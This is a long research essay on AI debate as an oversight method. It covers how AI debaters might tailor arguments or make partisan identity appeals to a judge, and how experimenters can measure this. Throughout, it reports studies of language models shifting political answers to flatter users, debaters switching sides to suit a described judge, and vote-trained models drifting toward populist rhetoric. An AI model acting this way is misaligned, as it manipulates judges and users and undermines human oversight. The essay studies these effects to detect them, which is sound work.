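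Training data can change how much a model favors left-wing speakers. Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tuned two models on political text from 52,304 articles, using either the Wikipedia version of each article or the version in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The smaller model gave left-wing speakers an advantage of 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. For the larger model, the advantage was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. After training on Grokipedia, the smaller model's raw adoption rate was higher for right-wing speakers, but the adjusted figure is better described as no clear advantage for either side. A developer could therefore change an AI judge's political leanings unintentionally by choosing different training text.

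Speakers who took the same position still argued for it differently. The left-wing speaker who opposed a tax increase talked about workers, while the right-wing speaker talked about state overreach. The models may have favored one argument over the other, in which case the 13.6 points reflect something closer to values than to group attachment, and deleting party names from these conversations might not change the result. A direct test would give an AI judge the same argument about state overreach with no label, with a left-wing party's name and with a right-wing party's name, and compare the verdicts.

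## Changing the judge's apparent identity to see whether arguments change

A debater that knows Robert leans right may argue for the carbon tax differently to him than it would to Laura. Stripping identity cues from the finished transcript measures how they affected the verdict, but doesn't show whether the debater chose them with Robert in mind. An experimenter can test for this tailoring by giving the debaters the same question and sides and changing only the description of the judge.

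The design comes from discrimination studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications under different names. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers were less likely to call back applicants whose names suggested they were Black, as Timoneda (2026) recounts in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. In an AI debate, the debater replaces the employer and the description of the judge replaces the name.

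Most of the evidence comes from language models answering a user's questions without a debate opponent. Two AI debate experiments described the judge to the debaters, but neither was designed to compare arguments written for left-wing judges with those written for right-wing ones.

### Subtracting the differences between reruns

Suppose Debater A writes an opening statement for the carbon tax twice, once for a judge described as a supporter of the left-wing party and once for a judge described as a supporter of the right-wing party. The statements will probably differ even if the description has no effect, because language models usually write something slightly different each time. The experimenter therefore needs several statements for each description, to measure how much they vary when the description stays the same.

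Differences in content are the easiest to score. The experimenter lists the arguments in two statements and calculates the share that appear in only one. The score ranges from 0% for identical lists to 100% for lists with nothing in common.

| Statements compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| One for each party's judge | 41% |
| Two for the left-wing judge | 29% |
| Two for the right-wing judge | 33% |

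The two rerun figures average 31%, so

tailoring = 41 − 31 = 10 percentage points

If the description made no difference, the result would differ from zero only by chance. With twenty statements for each description, there are 400 left–right pairs but only 40 separate statements, so treating the pairs as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. The experimenter can instead shuffle the party labels among the 40 statements many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a result of 10 points or more. The experimenter then needs to repeat the procedure on other questions.

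Opening statements are the best place to test whether debaters tailor their arguments to the judge's apparent identity. In later turns, Debater B may change its arguments only because Debater A changed its own, which would be miscounted as tailoring by B.

Counting arguments misses changes in tone. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), an audit of persuasive text that language models write for different demographic groups, examines style and persuasive framing as well as content. The score also doesn't show the direction of a change. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which covers international conflicts, measures direction by having an AI judge compare two responses written for users who differ only in nationality, without telling the judge which response was for which user. The second response may favour the user's country more, favour it less, differ in some other way or not differ. In a debate with assigned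 sides, both of A's statements support the tax, so raters would have to say which one seems aimed at the political right.

### Placebo descriptions and a question about pizza

Some of the 10 points may come from debaters reacting to any personal detail about the judge, political or not. Placebo descriptions with no political content can test this. If statements for a judge who swims and a judge who plays the piano differ by 4 points more than reruns do, politics accounts for only about 6 of the 10 points.

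A finding of no tailoring is also ambiguous, because the debater may be unable to tailor its arguments or the measure may be too crude to detect it. Timoneda addressed this by including a question on which tailoring is harmless. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed an opinion through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. When the question was whether pineapple belongs on pizza, all six systems moved towards the user's opinion. The systems were therefore able to tailor their answers, so inability does not explain any restraint on political topics.

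On abortion, GPT-5.5's average position ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. Gemma 4 declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. An audit that discarded refusals would have missed most of the difference in how Claude responded to these groups, so a debate audit should record when a debater hedges or declines to argue.

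### Six models and a conservative questioner

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found the largest effects of stating the questioner's party, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They collected 30,990 responses from six models to standard political questionnaires. They added a sentence to some of the prompts, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On the 500 survey questions that most divide American partisans, they checked whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

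| Questioner | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence cut the Democrat-leaning share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far each model's answers were from those of each party's supporters, and they describe the rightward shift on that measure as eight times as large as the leftward one.

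That ratio is hard to interpret because models that already agree with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions have little room to move left. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the rightward shift is about three times the leftward one in percentage points but less than twice as large in log-odds. The eightfold ratio also has a denominator close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive sentence no longer reduced the measured distance between the models' answers and those of Democrats, while the conservative shift barely changed.

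They suggest that the asymmetry may also arise because the models already assume the questioner leans left. When they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no description of the questioner, 87% with the progressive sentence and 19% with the conservative one. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, the models nearly always said a researcher, pollster or academic.

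Models that leaned further left at the start moved further right for a conservative (a correlation of 0.80), which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign that the models were accommodating the questioner. They acknowledge that a ceiling would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations may both be right. With six models, the correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Testing questions on which models start near the middle would leave their answers equal room to shift left or right.

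Their placebos show why such descriptions are needed. On the 30 most partisan questions, the conservative sentence moved answers 0.47 units away from Democrats' answers, and the progressive one moved them 0.07 units closer. Describing a retiree filling in a postal survey moved them 0.03 units away, and describing a student doing civics homework hardly moved them. The conservative effect is far larger than any placebo's, but the progressive effect is only about twice the size of the retiree's. The retiree may not be a perfect placebo, since models may associate older people with conservative views.

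It is also unclear whether the models treated "As a conservative Republican" as information about the user or as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the second reading cannot fully explain the results, but concede that it probably contributes. A debate experiment can largely avoid the problem by describing the judge in the third person.

### Debaters that choose the judge's side

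These models could change their position to suit a user, but a debater with an assigned side cannot. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let debaters choose their side. They asked four models for their views on 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. They then described a judge likely to disagree and asked each model which side it wanted to defend. In one case the model had put duty above retribution, so they described the judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.

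All four models switched from their earlier position much more often when they had a description of the judge. They rarely switched without one, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so having an opponent doesn't consistently increase or reduce this kind of tailoring.

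The descriptions concerned moral character, not party, and the experiment had no placebo judges. It also can't show whether switching helped, because the model that gave the verdicts had no persona and was told to be objective. Switching might even have hurt the debaters' chances, since they won more often when defending positions they had held beforehand.

### Crossing the shown identity with the real one

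To find out whether tailoring works, an experimenter has to vary the identity shown to the debater independently of the judge's actual identity. In half the debates shown to left-leaning judges, the debater believes the judge leans right, and in half of those shown to right-leaning judges, the debater believes the judge leans left. Suppose only Debater A receives a description of the judge, and A wins these shares of the verdicts when arguing for the carbon tax.

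| | Left-leaning judges | Right-leaning judges |
|---|---|---|
| A believes the judge leans left | 72% | 34% |
| A believes the judge leans right | 66% | 42% |

Describing the judge correctly raises A's win rate by 6 points among left-leaning judges and 8 points among right-leaning ones, an average of 7. This effect doesn't show in A's overall win rate, which is 53% in the top row and 54% in the bottom row.

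If both groups instead preferred the arguments written for right-leaning judges, those arguments would simply be more persuasive. If the transcripts differed but the rows of the table did not, A would be tailoring its arguments without effect.

The experimenter can show each transcript to judges from both parties, so the two columns compare reactions to the same text. Detecting the pattern more than 80% of the time would still take about 1,400 judges, each giving one verdict. Debater B receives no description of the judge because, if both debaters tailored their arguments to the same judge, the effects could cancel out. A separate experiment that gives both debaters the description would show how much tailoring matters when neither has an information advantage.

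### Why accuracy did not change when debaters knew the judge

Rahman and colleagues ran part of this design with persona judges, which may not be good substitutes for partisan humans. Each judge was a GPT-4o model given the demographics, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant. In one condition, the debaters saw the same profile, including the judge's answers to 13 questions about the disease, and were told to use it to their advantage. In the other, they knew nothing about the judge. Judges were correct 78.5% of the time with informed debaters and 77.3% with uninformed ones.

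Rahman and colleagues present personalised debates as particularly promising, but a 1.2-point difference is weak support for this. If each figure comes from about 450 debates, the number their human judges completed, the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to a 7-point gain. The two sets of debater instructions also differed in other ways. For example, only the informed debaters read that they would lose points for repeating an argument.

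The similar accuracy doesn't show that the debaters ignored the profiles, either. Both sides had the same profile, and both could use it:

log-odds(the true side wins) = advantage from better arguments + tailoring by the true side − tailoring by the false side

If tailoring helps both sides equally, the last two terms cancel, however large they are. Tailoring could also make 10 wrong verdicts in 100 right and 10 right verdicts wrong, which would change a fifth of the verdicts but leave accuracy the same. Comparing the transcripts would reveal tailoring in either case, and giving only one debater the judge's profile would show how much it helped. The experiment also had no condition in which debaters received the wrong profile, so its results cannot show whether the arguments suited a particular judge or would have worked on anyone.

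### Answering a concern or appealing to a group

Suppose A learns that Robert runs a haulage firm and explains how a rebate would offset his higher fuel costs. This argument is tailored to Robert, but it helps him judge how the tax would affect him, and someone from another party could check the reasoning. If A instead tells him that true conservatives have always believed in paying their own way, A is appealing to his group identity. A 7-point gain from tailoring could come from either kind of argument.

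An experimenter can separate responses to a judge's concerns from responses to the judge's party by varying the two independently. This takes four judges: a right-wing and a left-wing judge who are worried about fuel costs, and one from each side with no stated worry. If debaters argue about fuel whenever the judge mentions it, regardless of party, they are answering a concern. Arguments that appear only for right-wing judges, whether or not those judges mention fuel, are responses to the party label. Some of these will be guesses about what people on the right care about rather than appeals to loyalty, so someone still has to read them.

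Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used a similar design with 13 models outside a debate. They told each model the user's political type, the user's opinion on a policy, both or neither, and had AI raters score the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The models that shifted most toward the user's political type tended to shift least toward the user's opinion. Kimi-K2.5's replies were 15.8 points further right for right-wing types than for left-wing ones, but 5.2 points further left for users who stated a right-leaning opinion than for those who stated a left-leaning one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the type made a difference of 4.6 points and the opinion 10.3.

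When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5's reply still moved 6.9 points to the right. A debater that did this might address Robert as a typical member of his party even after he told it he disagreed with the party. The exact figure is uncertain because the raters agreed less when a reply responded to both the user's described identity and their stated opinion. Each political type also came with a summary of the group's politics, so the test did not measure the effect of a party name alone.

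Tailoring to identity may also be harder to spot than tailoring to opinion. The raters found that 18% of replies treated one position as the only defensible one when the model had no information about the user, compared with 38% when it had the user's opinion and 30% when it had the user's political type. Someone reading a single transcript could easily miss tailoring that would be obvious next to the version written for another judge.

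### What hiding the judge's identity prevents

The simplest precaution is to tell debaters nothing about the judge. In the prompt for their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues told debaters only that a judge would decide the winner. A debater with no other information about the judge cannot tailor its arguments to the judge's identity.

A debater may still learn about the judge if he can ask questions, as Rahman and colleagues' human judges could after each round. For example, asking whether the government would waste the revenue suggests a political outlook. Timoneda's users stated opinions without naming a party, and every system could rank them correctly on an ideological scale. On abortion, the effect of the user's politics on DeepSeek's replies roughly tripled between the first statement of opinion and the fourth.

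Such guesses carry over to new subjects. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters and found that it adapted its answers on unrelated topics to match. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models guessed people's political views from past interactions, and most people rated the guesses somewhat or very accurate. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues included user biographies among the political cues they tested.

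An experimenter could have someone rewrite the judge's questions in neutral language before the debaters see them. Running the audit with both the original and rewritten questions would show how much tailoring the rewriting prevented.

Hiding the judge also does not stop debaters from imagining one, as Törnberg and Schimmel's models apparently did, or from learning in training what most judges like. Suppose 70% of the judges in training lean left, and an appeal gains a debater 8 points with them but loses it 8 points with the rest. The average gain is 3.2 points (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8), so training will encourage the appeal even if the debater never sees a description of a judge. Using an equal number of judges from each party would remove that incentive, but not the incentive to use appeals that work on judges from both parties.

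Even if the debaters don't know who Robert is, he knows which side his party takes and can vote for it out of loyalty. Hiding his identity also makes the debate less useful to him, because a debater that doesn't know he runs a haulage firm has no reason to explain how the tax would affect it. Letting judges list their concerns without naming a party would restore some of that usefulness, but debaters could probably guess the party from a list that starts with fuel prices and government waste.

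## Counting identity appeals in debates and checking whether they win

A debater that knows a judge leans right may start talking about what conservatives believe. To find out whether it does, coders have to read the transcripts and mark every appeal to party loyalty. An experimenter can then count the appeals and check how the judges voted. It is harder to establish whether the appeals win votes, because debaters choose when to make them.

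Two studies of AI debate are relevant to this test, though neither coded identity appeals. The other evidence comes from settings without debate, where AI systems worked in group discussions or tried to persuade people and simulated voters.

### What counts as an identity appeal

A debater makes an identity appeal by giving a political group as the reason for a verdict, for example by inviting judges to side with their own group or against one they dislike. An identity cue that the debater does not use as a reason does not count.

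An appeal to values offers a reason that people in any party could accept if they shared the value, such as that polluters should pay for the damage they cause. A factual statement about a party is one a reader could check, such as how its members voted on an earlier tax. To tell either from an identity appeal, coders can delete the group from the sentence and see whether a reason for the verdict remains. No reason remains when "conservative" is deleted from "No true conservative would vote for this tax." Three other sentences from the carbon-tax debate are harder to code.

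| Sentence | Identity appeal | Value appeal | Fact about a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Conservatives pay their own way, and this tax makes polluters do the same." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Two former leaders of the right-wing party support this tax." | No | No | Yes |
| "People who drive to work would be paying for an idea from people who never have to." | Yes | Yes | No |

The idea that people should pay their own way supports the tax even without the word "conservatives". But the debater also tied that idea to being a conservative, so coders should mark both the argument and the identity appeal. If they could give each sentence only one label, they would have to leave one of these out.

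The former leaders' support is an identity cue. It becomes an appeal if the debater adds "so no conservative should oppose it". Coders therefore need to read each sentence in context.

The sentence about driving to work doesn't name a party. Its point about who pays is a fairness argument, while the remark about whose idea it was sets one group against another. Whether those groups are political depends on the reader, so the experimenter can ask separate readers which party each group supports and count the sentence as an identity appeal only if most give the same answer.

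Coders should not know the verdict or the judge's politics, since either could affect what they notice. They should not count it as an identity appeal when a debater quotes an opponent's appeal to criticise it. The experimenter should draft the coding rules on one set of transcripts and test them on another.

Counting words is quicker but cruder. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) reports counts of moral words in group discussions that included AI agents. Words about loyalty made up an estimated 2.8% of the text, compared with 7.8% for care and 2.6% for fairness, and 71% of utterances contained no moral words. Counting loyalty separately is useful here, but loyalty words can refer to a family or a work team as well as a party. A word count would also probably miss the sentence about driving to work.

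### Checking human and model coders

Agreement rates look impressive when the thing being coded is rare. Suppose two people each mark 50 of 1,000 sentences as identity appeals, but only 20 of those sentences are the same. They still agree on 94% of sentences, because both left 920 unmarked. If each had picked 50 sentences at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5%. The kappa statistic corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

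kappa = (94 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these coders need clearer rules.

A language model can code far more transcripts than people can, but people have to check both what it marks and what it leaves out. Suppose the model marks 60 of 1,000 sentences as identity appeals, and human coders confirm 40. The coders also read 200 of the 940 unmarked sentences and find 2 appeals, which suggests that the model missed about 9. About two-thirds of the sentences it marks are therefore appeals, and it finds roughly four-fifths of all the appeals.

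Those rates need checking separately for left-wing and right-wing appeals. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models accepted arguments from left-wing speakers more readily. A model with that leaning, when coding the appeals, might treat "progressives believe" as a value and "conservatives believe" as an appeal to loyalty. The count would then show a partisan difference that came from the model's coding.

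### Persuasion strategies in the COVID-19 debates

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash code the arguments in their COVID-19 experiment for 11 persuasion strategies taken from research on talking people out of conspiracy theories. Each model rated each strategy from 1 (not used) to 4 (used extensively), and a strategy counted as present if the average rating was moderate or high.

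Debaters used conflicting evidence, meaning facts that contradict the other side's claims, in about 67% of debates. They encouraged critical thinking in 25% to 28% and offered alternative explanations in 23% to 27%. They rarely built rapport, encouraged empathy or told stories. Consultants used conflicting evidence less often, in 43% to 56% of cases, but some of that difference comes from the format, because only debaters have an opponent to contradict.

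The correlation between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, depending on the strategy. This is moderate agreement, but the correlation could be the same even if one model consistently gave higher ratings than the other. The models could also agree on a rating because they both made the same mistake.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate encourages reasoning from evidence. But the debaters may have reasoned this way because the researchers told them that evidence quality was crucial and that unsupported claims would lose points. The instructions also allowed persuasive rhetoric and put winning ahead of complete honesty, but GPT-4o had not been trained on the judges' verdicts, so it couldn't learn which rhetoric won.

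The results are even less informative about identity appeals, since none of the 11 strategies covers them. The nearest is finding common ground, defined as building on beliefs or values shared with the other person. A coder might put both "we conservatives pay our own way" and "we both want people to stay healthy" in that category. The debaters also knew nothing about the human judges' politics, so they had little reason to appeal to one party over another.

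### What training on votes might change

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win votes. The models wrote campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and 20 simulated voters with different personas chose between pairs of statements. One training method had the model imitate the statements that most voters preferred. The other also had it predict the voters' stated thoughts. GPT-4o then coded the statements for populist rhetoric, and people checked its accuracy.

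| Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Also predicting voters' thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

In one example, the untrained model called the candidate a defender of the Constitution. After training, it wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which is much closer to an identity appeal.

El and Zou describe the largest rise as 12.5%, which is relative to the starting rate and amounts to 3.3 percentage points. Each version had 1,024 test candidates. If each version wrote one statement per candidate and the statements were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. All four trained versions moved in the same direction, so the result is suggestive, but the test involved no debates or human voters. It also doesn't show that populism won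 the extra votes, because training changed other things about the statements too.

### Why a raw win rate misleads

Comparing how often debaters win with and without identity appeals can hide the effect of those appeals. Suppose an appeal always raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but debaters mostly use it when their case is weak. Debaters who make appeals could then win less often than those who don't, even though the appeals help them.

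| | Wins with an appeal | Wins without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong case | 75 of 100 (75%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| Weak case | 175 of 500 (35%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All debates | 250 of 600 (42%) | 780 of 1,400 (56%) |

Overall, debaters who appeal to identity have a win rate 14 percentage points lower, so an experimenter who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the appeals backfire.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose identity appeals have no effect, and a debater wins 70% of the time with judges from the party that favours its side and 30% of the time with the others. If it can guess a judge's party, it may make an appeal to 60% of the friendly judges and only 10% of the rest. If the two groups are the same size, it will win 64% of debates with an appeal and 42% of those without one.

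The experimenter could partly adjust for the strength of the case by having raters score each side's arguments with the identity appeals removed, then comparing debates with similar scores. But a debater may turn to identity because it recognises a weakness that the raters miss, or do so late in the debate because its other arguments have failed. The adjusted win rate would then still be wrong by an unknown amount.

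### Adding manipulation at random

An experimenter can avoid these problems by deciding which debates contain the feature. Liu and colleagues did this with their detective stories. For each of four stories, they wrote one plain debate and 16 versions that manipulated one side, making 68 debates in total. In half of the manipulated versions, that side was the one accusing the culprit.

The debates had six turns, two each for describing the scene, making accusations and giving rebuttals. The scene descriptions never changed. In the other turns, the manipulated side did one of four things: it kept returning to a fact from its opening, used fallacies, described ordinary facts in technical language, or made longer arguments. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and earned a bonus for picking the culprit.

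| Manipulated side | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6-point shift towards the manipulated side is half the difference between 66.9% and 49.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Compared with plain debates, manipulating the first speaker's turns did not raise that speaker's share above 70.8%. Only 72 judges read plain debates, so this could easily be chance, but it makes the study better evidence that it matters which side's turns are manipulated than that each side gains from manipulation.

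The separate estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for returning to an opening fact, 7.2 for technical language and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged each kind, and the study cannot show whether one works better than another. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason with its own supporting facts, so some of the estimate for length may reflect judges responding sensibly to more evidence.

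Two features of the design limit how far the 8.6-point result applies to ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed a model judge, and they left the opponent's turns as they were in the plain debate, so nobody pointed out the manipulation. In a live debate, an opponent could tell the judge that the technical language added nothing.

The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but they named the side after voting, and people who had just rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. The experimenters randomly assigned the manipulation but not who noticed it, so this comparison has the same problem as raw win rates.

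### The matching experiment on identity

None of the four manipulations was an identity appeal. The closest was one of the seven fallacies, judging a claim by its origin. Liu and colleagues illustrated it with a proposal rejected because it came from a rival school. Detective stories offer little basis for such an appeal, because neither suspect belongs to the judge's party.

An experiment could test identity appeals with two versions of Debater B's opening in the carbon-tax debate. One ends, "People should keep what they earn, so vote against this tax." The other ends, "Conservatives believe people should keep what they earn, so vote against this tax." Both appeal to the same value, but only the second attaches it to a group. A matching pair would have Debater A make the same kind of appeal to progressives. Suppose judges side with B at the following rates.

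| | Value only | Value and identity | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning judges | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Left-leaning judges | 30% | 28% | −2 |

The appeal widens the ideology gap from 40 points to 50. If both groups had moved 3 points towards B, the added words would simply have been more persuasive. Detecting the 10-point change 80% of the time would take about 2,500 judges giving one verdict each, nearly seven times as many as Liu and colleagues had. Their participants lived in 35 countries, but this experiment needs judges who share a party system.

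Every version should state both parties' positions on the tax at the top, so that the phrase "Conservatives believe" gives judges less new information. The experimenter should also randomise which side speaks first. Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but that side spoke first in the same two stories every time, and those stories may have been easier.

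In the debates shown to a random half of the judges, Debater A should have a chance to answer the appeal. If the appeal loses its effect when A replies that conservatives disagree about carbon taxes, the debate has corrected the problem by itself.

Researchers have already given AI persuaders identity-based messages. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) describes a chatbot that talked to white Americans about Latin American immigrants. Its instructions differed only in whether it promoted a shared identity as US residents, a dual identity or separate identities, and there was also a control condition. This design is a good model for varying only the identity message, although a whole conversation about identity is a much stronger treatment than one sentence in a debate.

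Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, randomly assigned eight persuasion strategies to AI systems talking to British adults about real petitions. One strategy encouraged people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values, an appeal to personal rather than party identity. Every strategy increased signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points compared with a conversation about something else. Giving information about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signing least.

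It isn't clear which pattern would apply to a debate verdict, which is neither an attitude rating nor a petition signature. The identity experiment should record both the verdict and the judge's probability that the tax would cut emissions. If an appeal changes verdicts but not those probabilities, it probably did not work by changing what judges believed about emissions.

Randomly adding identity appeals to debates measures how they affect verdicts, but not how often debaters would use them. To measure that, the experimenter could train debaters on verdicts from partisan judges and have coders count identity appeals before and after training. An 8-point effect would matter little if trained debaters made such appeals in one debate in a hundred, but a great deal if they made them in most debates.

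## Using judges' stated reasons to infer what drove the verdict

The easiest way to find out why a judge sided with one debater is to ask. Judges write a few sentences explaining their verdict after giving it, and coders sort the reasons by type. But people often don't know what influenced their decisions, and they give reasons anyway. Most of the evidence on this comes from psychology experiments and tests of language models, though one study collected reasons from people judging AI debates.

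### Sorting the reasons

For the carbon-tax debate, the coding might look like this.

| What the judge wrote | Code |
|---|---|
| "The rebate would cover most families' extra costs." | Evidence |
| "People should keep what they earn." | Values |
| "I don't trust the economists A quoted." | Source trust |
| "Our side has always been against this." | Group loyalty |
| "B just sounded more sensible." | Other |

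As with identity appeals, coders should allow more than one code and should not know the judge's party. Even perfect coding only classifies what the judge wrote. The sentence about the economists, for instance, could reflect the economists' record or their politics.

### Why people misreport their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made the classic case against relying on people's stated reasons. In one experiment, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone said it had made no difference.

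Another of their experiments is closer to judging a debate. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less. But the accent was essentially the same in both versions, so their dislike of him must have made the accent irritating. Robert could make the same mistake if he dislikes the side that Debater A seems to speak for, finds A's arguments weak as a result, and then writes that weak arguments decided his vote.

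Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause someone to choose that way, without recalling how they made the choice. Outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same guesses about its effects as the participants did. On this account, people's reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

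People also sometimes report influences that didn't affect them. When a power saw ran outside the room during a film, 55% of viewers said the noise had lowered their ratings, but it had no detectable effect. A judge who attributes a verdict to party loyalty may therefore be wrong too.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken, so their results don't show how often people misreport in general. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

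### Cohen's students and their party

Cohen's students cited party loyalty mostly when explaining other people's opinions, although it is a noticeable and plausible cause that people might be expected to report. In the experiment on a job training programme, liberal students rated on a seven-point scale how much various factors had contributed to attitudes. They rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.4 for themselves, 5.2 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.6 for the average Republican.

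Students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme also gave more weight to its details than those who did not (6.0 against 5.2). Anyone coding the students' explanations would probably have found more appeals to evidence in the group the party had influenced.

Embarrassment could explain why participants denied that their party had influenced them, so in a follow-up on the welfare proposal, Cohen had students seal unsigned questionnaires in envelopes and drop them in a box. Students who were told that Democrats opposed the proposal supported it less, but they rated the party's influence only slightly higher than students who had no party information (3.4 against 2.9). With 29 students, that difference could easily be chance, but the study could also have missed a modest awareness of the party's influence.

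The students may have been partly right about their own reasons, since they may sincerely have objected to the menial jobs they imagined. But they didn't explain why they had imagined menial jobs.

### Defending answers they had not given

People can also give convincing reasons for opinions they never expressed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A slip of paper on the questionnaire then came away unnoticed, which reversed some of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should. The experimenters then asked participants to explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

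69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. The raters also tried to guess each person's rating from the explanation alone. Their guesses correlated at 0.59 with the ratings for genuine answers and 0.71 with those for reversed ones, so explanations of reversed answers matched the ratings at least as well as explanations of genuine answers did.

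Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick on party politics during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. The survey covered 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, including whether to raise petrol taxes. The experimenters secretly replaced answers from 113 voters with ones that favoured the opposing coalition. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them on the other side. People who described themselves as politically engaged were no better at noticing the changes.

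These experiments show that a fluent, sensible explanation is weak evidence that its reasons produced the answer, but the reasons people give for their real answers may still be true. A judge who has just read a whole debate also has more to remember than someone who has marked a rating scale in a park.

People may retain some trace of their original opinion. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), an Argentine version of the experiment, found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Unlike in Sweden, their voting intentions did not change. People also sometimes give identity as a reason. Among the Swedish voters whose voting intention did not change after they saw the false score, about half said they had ignored it because of their ideology or past votes. Perhaps people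 cite identity more readily when something openly contradicts it, which an ordinary debate does not do.

### When reports are informative

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked the wrong questions in their experiments. In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report what they were paying attention to if someone asks soon afterwards about something specific. If the question is vague, comes late or is about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer.

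They cite experiments in which reports made during a task matched behaviour almost perfectly. In one card-sorting study, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than judging a tax policy, and it gives people no reason to protect a party's reputation.

Their argument also exposes a limit that better questioning can't remove. People can't use memory to answer how they would have reacted under different conditions, because the event never happened. Asking whether identity drove a verdict means asking how the judge would have decided with a different identity. Robert can remember what he thought about the rebate, but he has no memory of judging the debate as a member of another party.

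An experimenter who follows Ericsson and Simon's advice would stop Robert after B's claim that a later government could keep the money and ask what he was thinking as he read it, instead of asking him later why he voted against the tax. If he says "typical of that lot", that is some evidence that he was thinking about party. If he doesn't mention a party, that is much weaker evidence that he wasn't, because, as Ericsson and Simon note, such reports are more reliable for what they contain than for what they omit.

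Interrupting a judge to ask what he is thinking may change his verdict. Ericsson and Simon expect that reporting thoughts will change people's thinking when it draws their attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. In the energy-law experiment described earlier, telling people they would have to justify their position removed the effect of party endorsements. The experimenter should therefore let some judges read the debate without interruption and compare their verdicts with those of the interrupted judges.

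### What judges of the detective debates wrote

Liu and colleagues invited the judges of their detective debates to explain their verdicts, and about two-thirds did. Two researchers coded 242 explanations. They chose the same main reason for 80% of them, then met to settle the rest. The most common reasons were a suspect's opportunity to commit the crime (92 judges), physical evidence (56) and suspicious behaviour (38).

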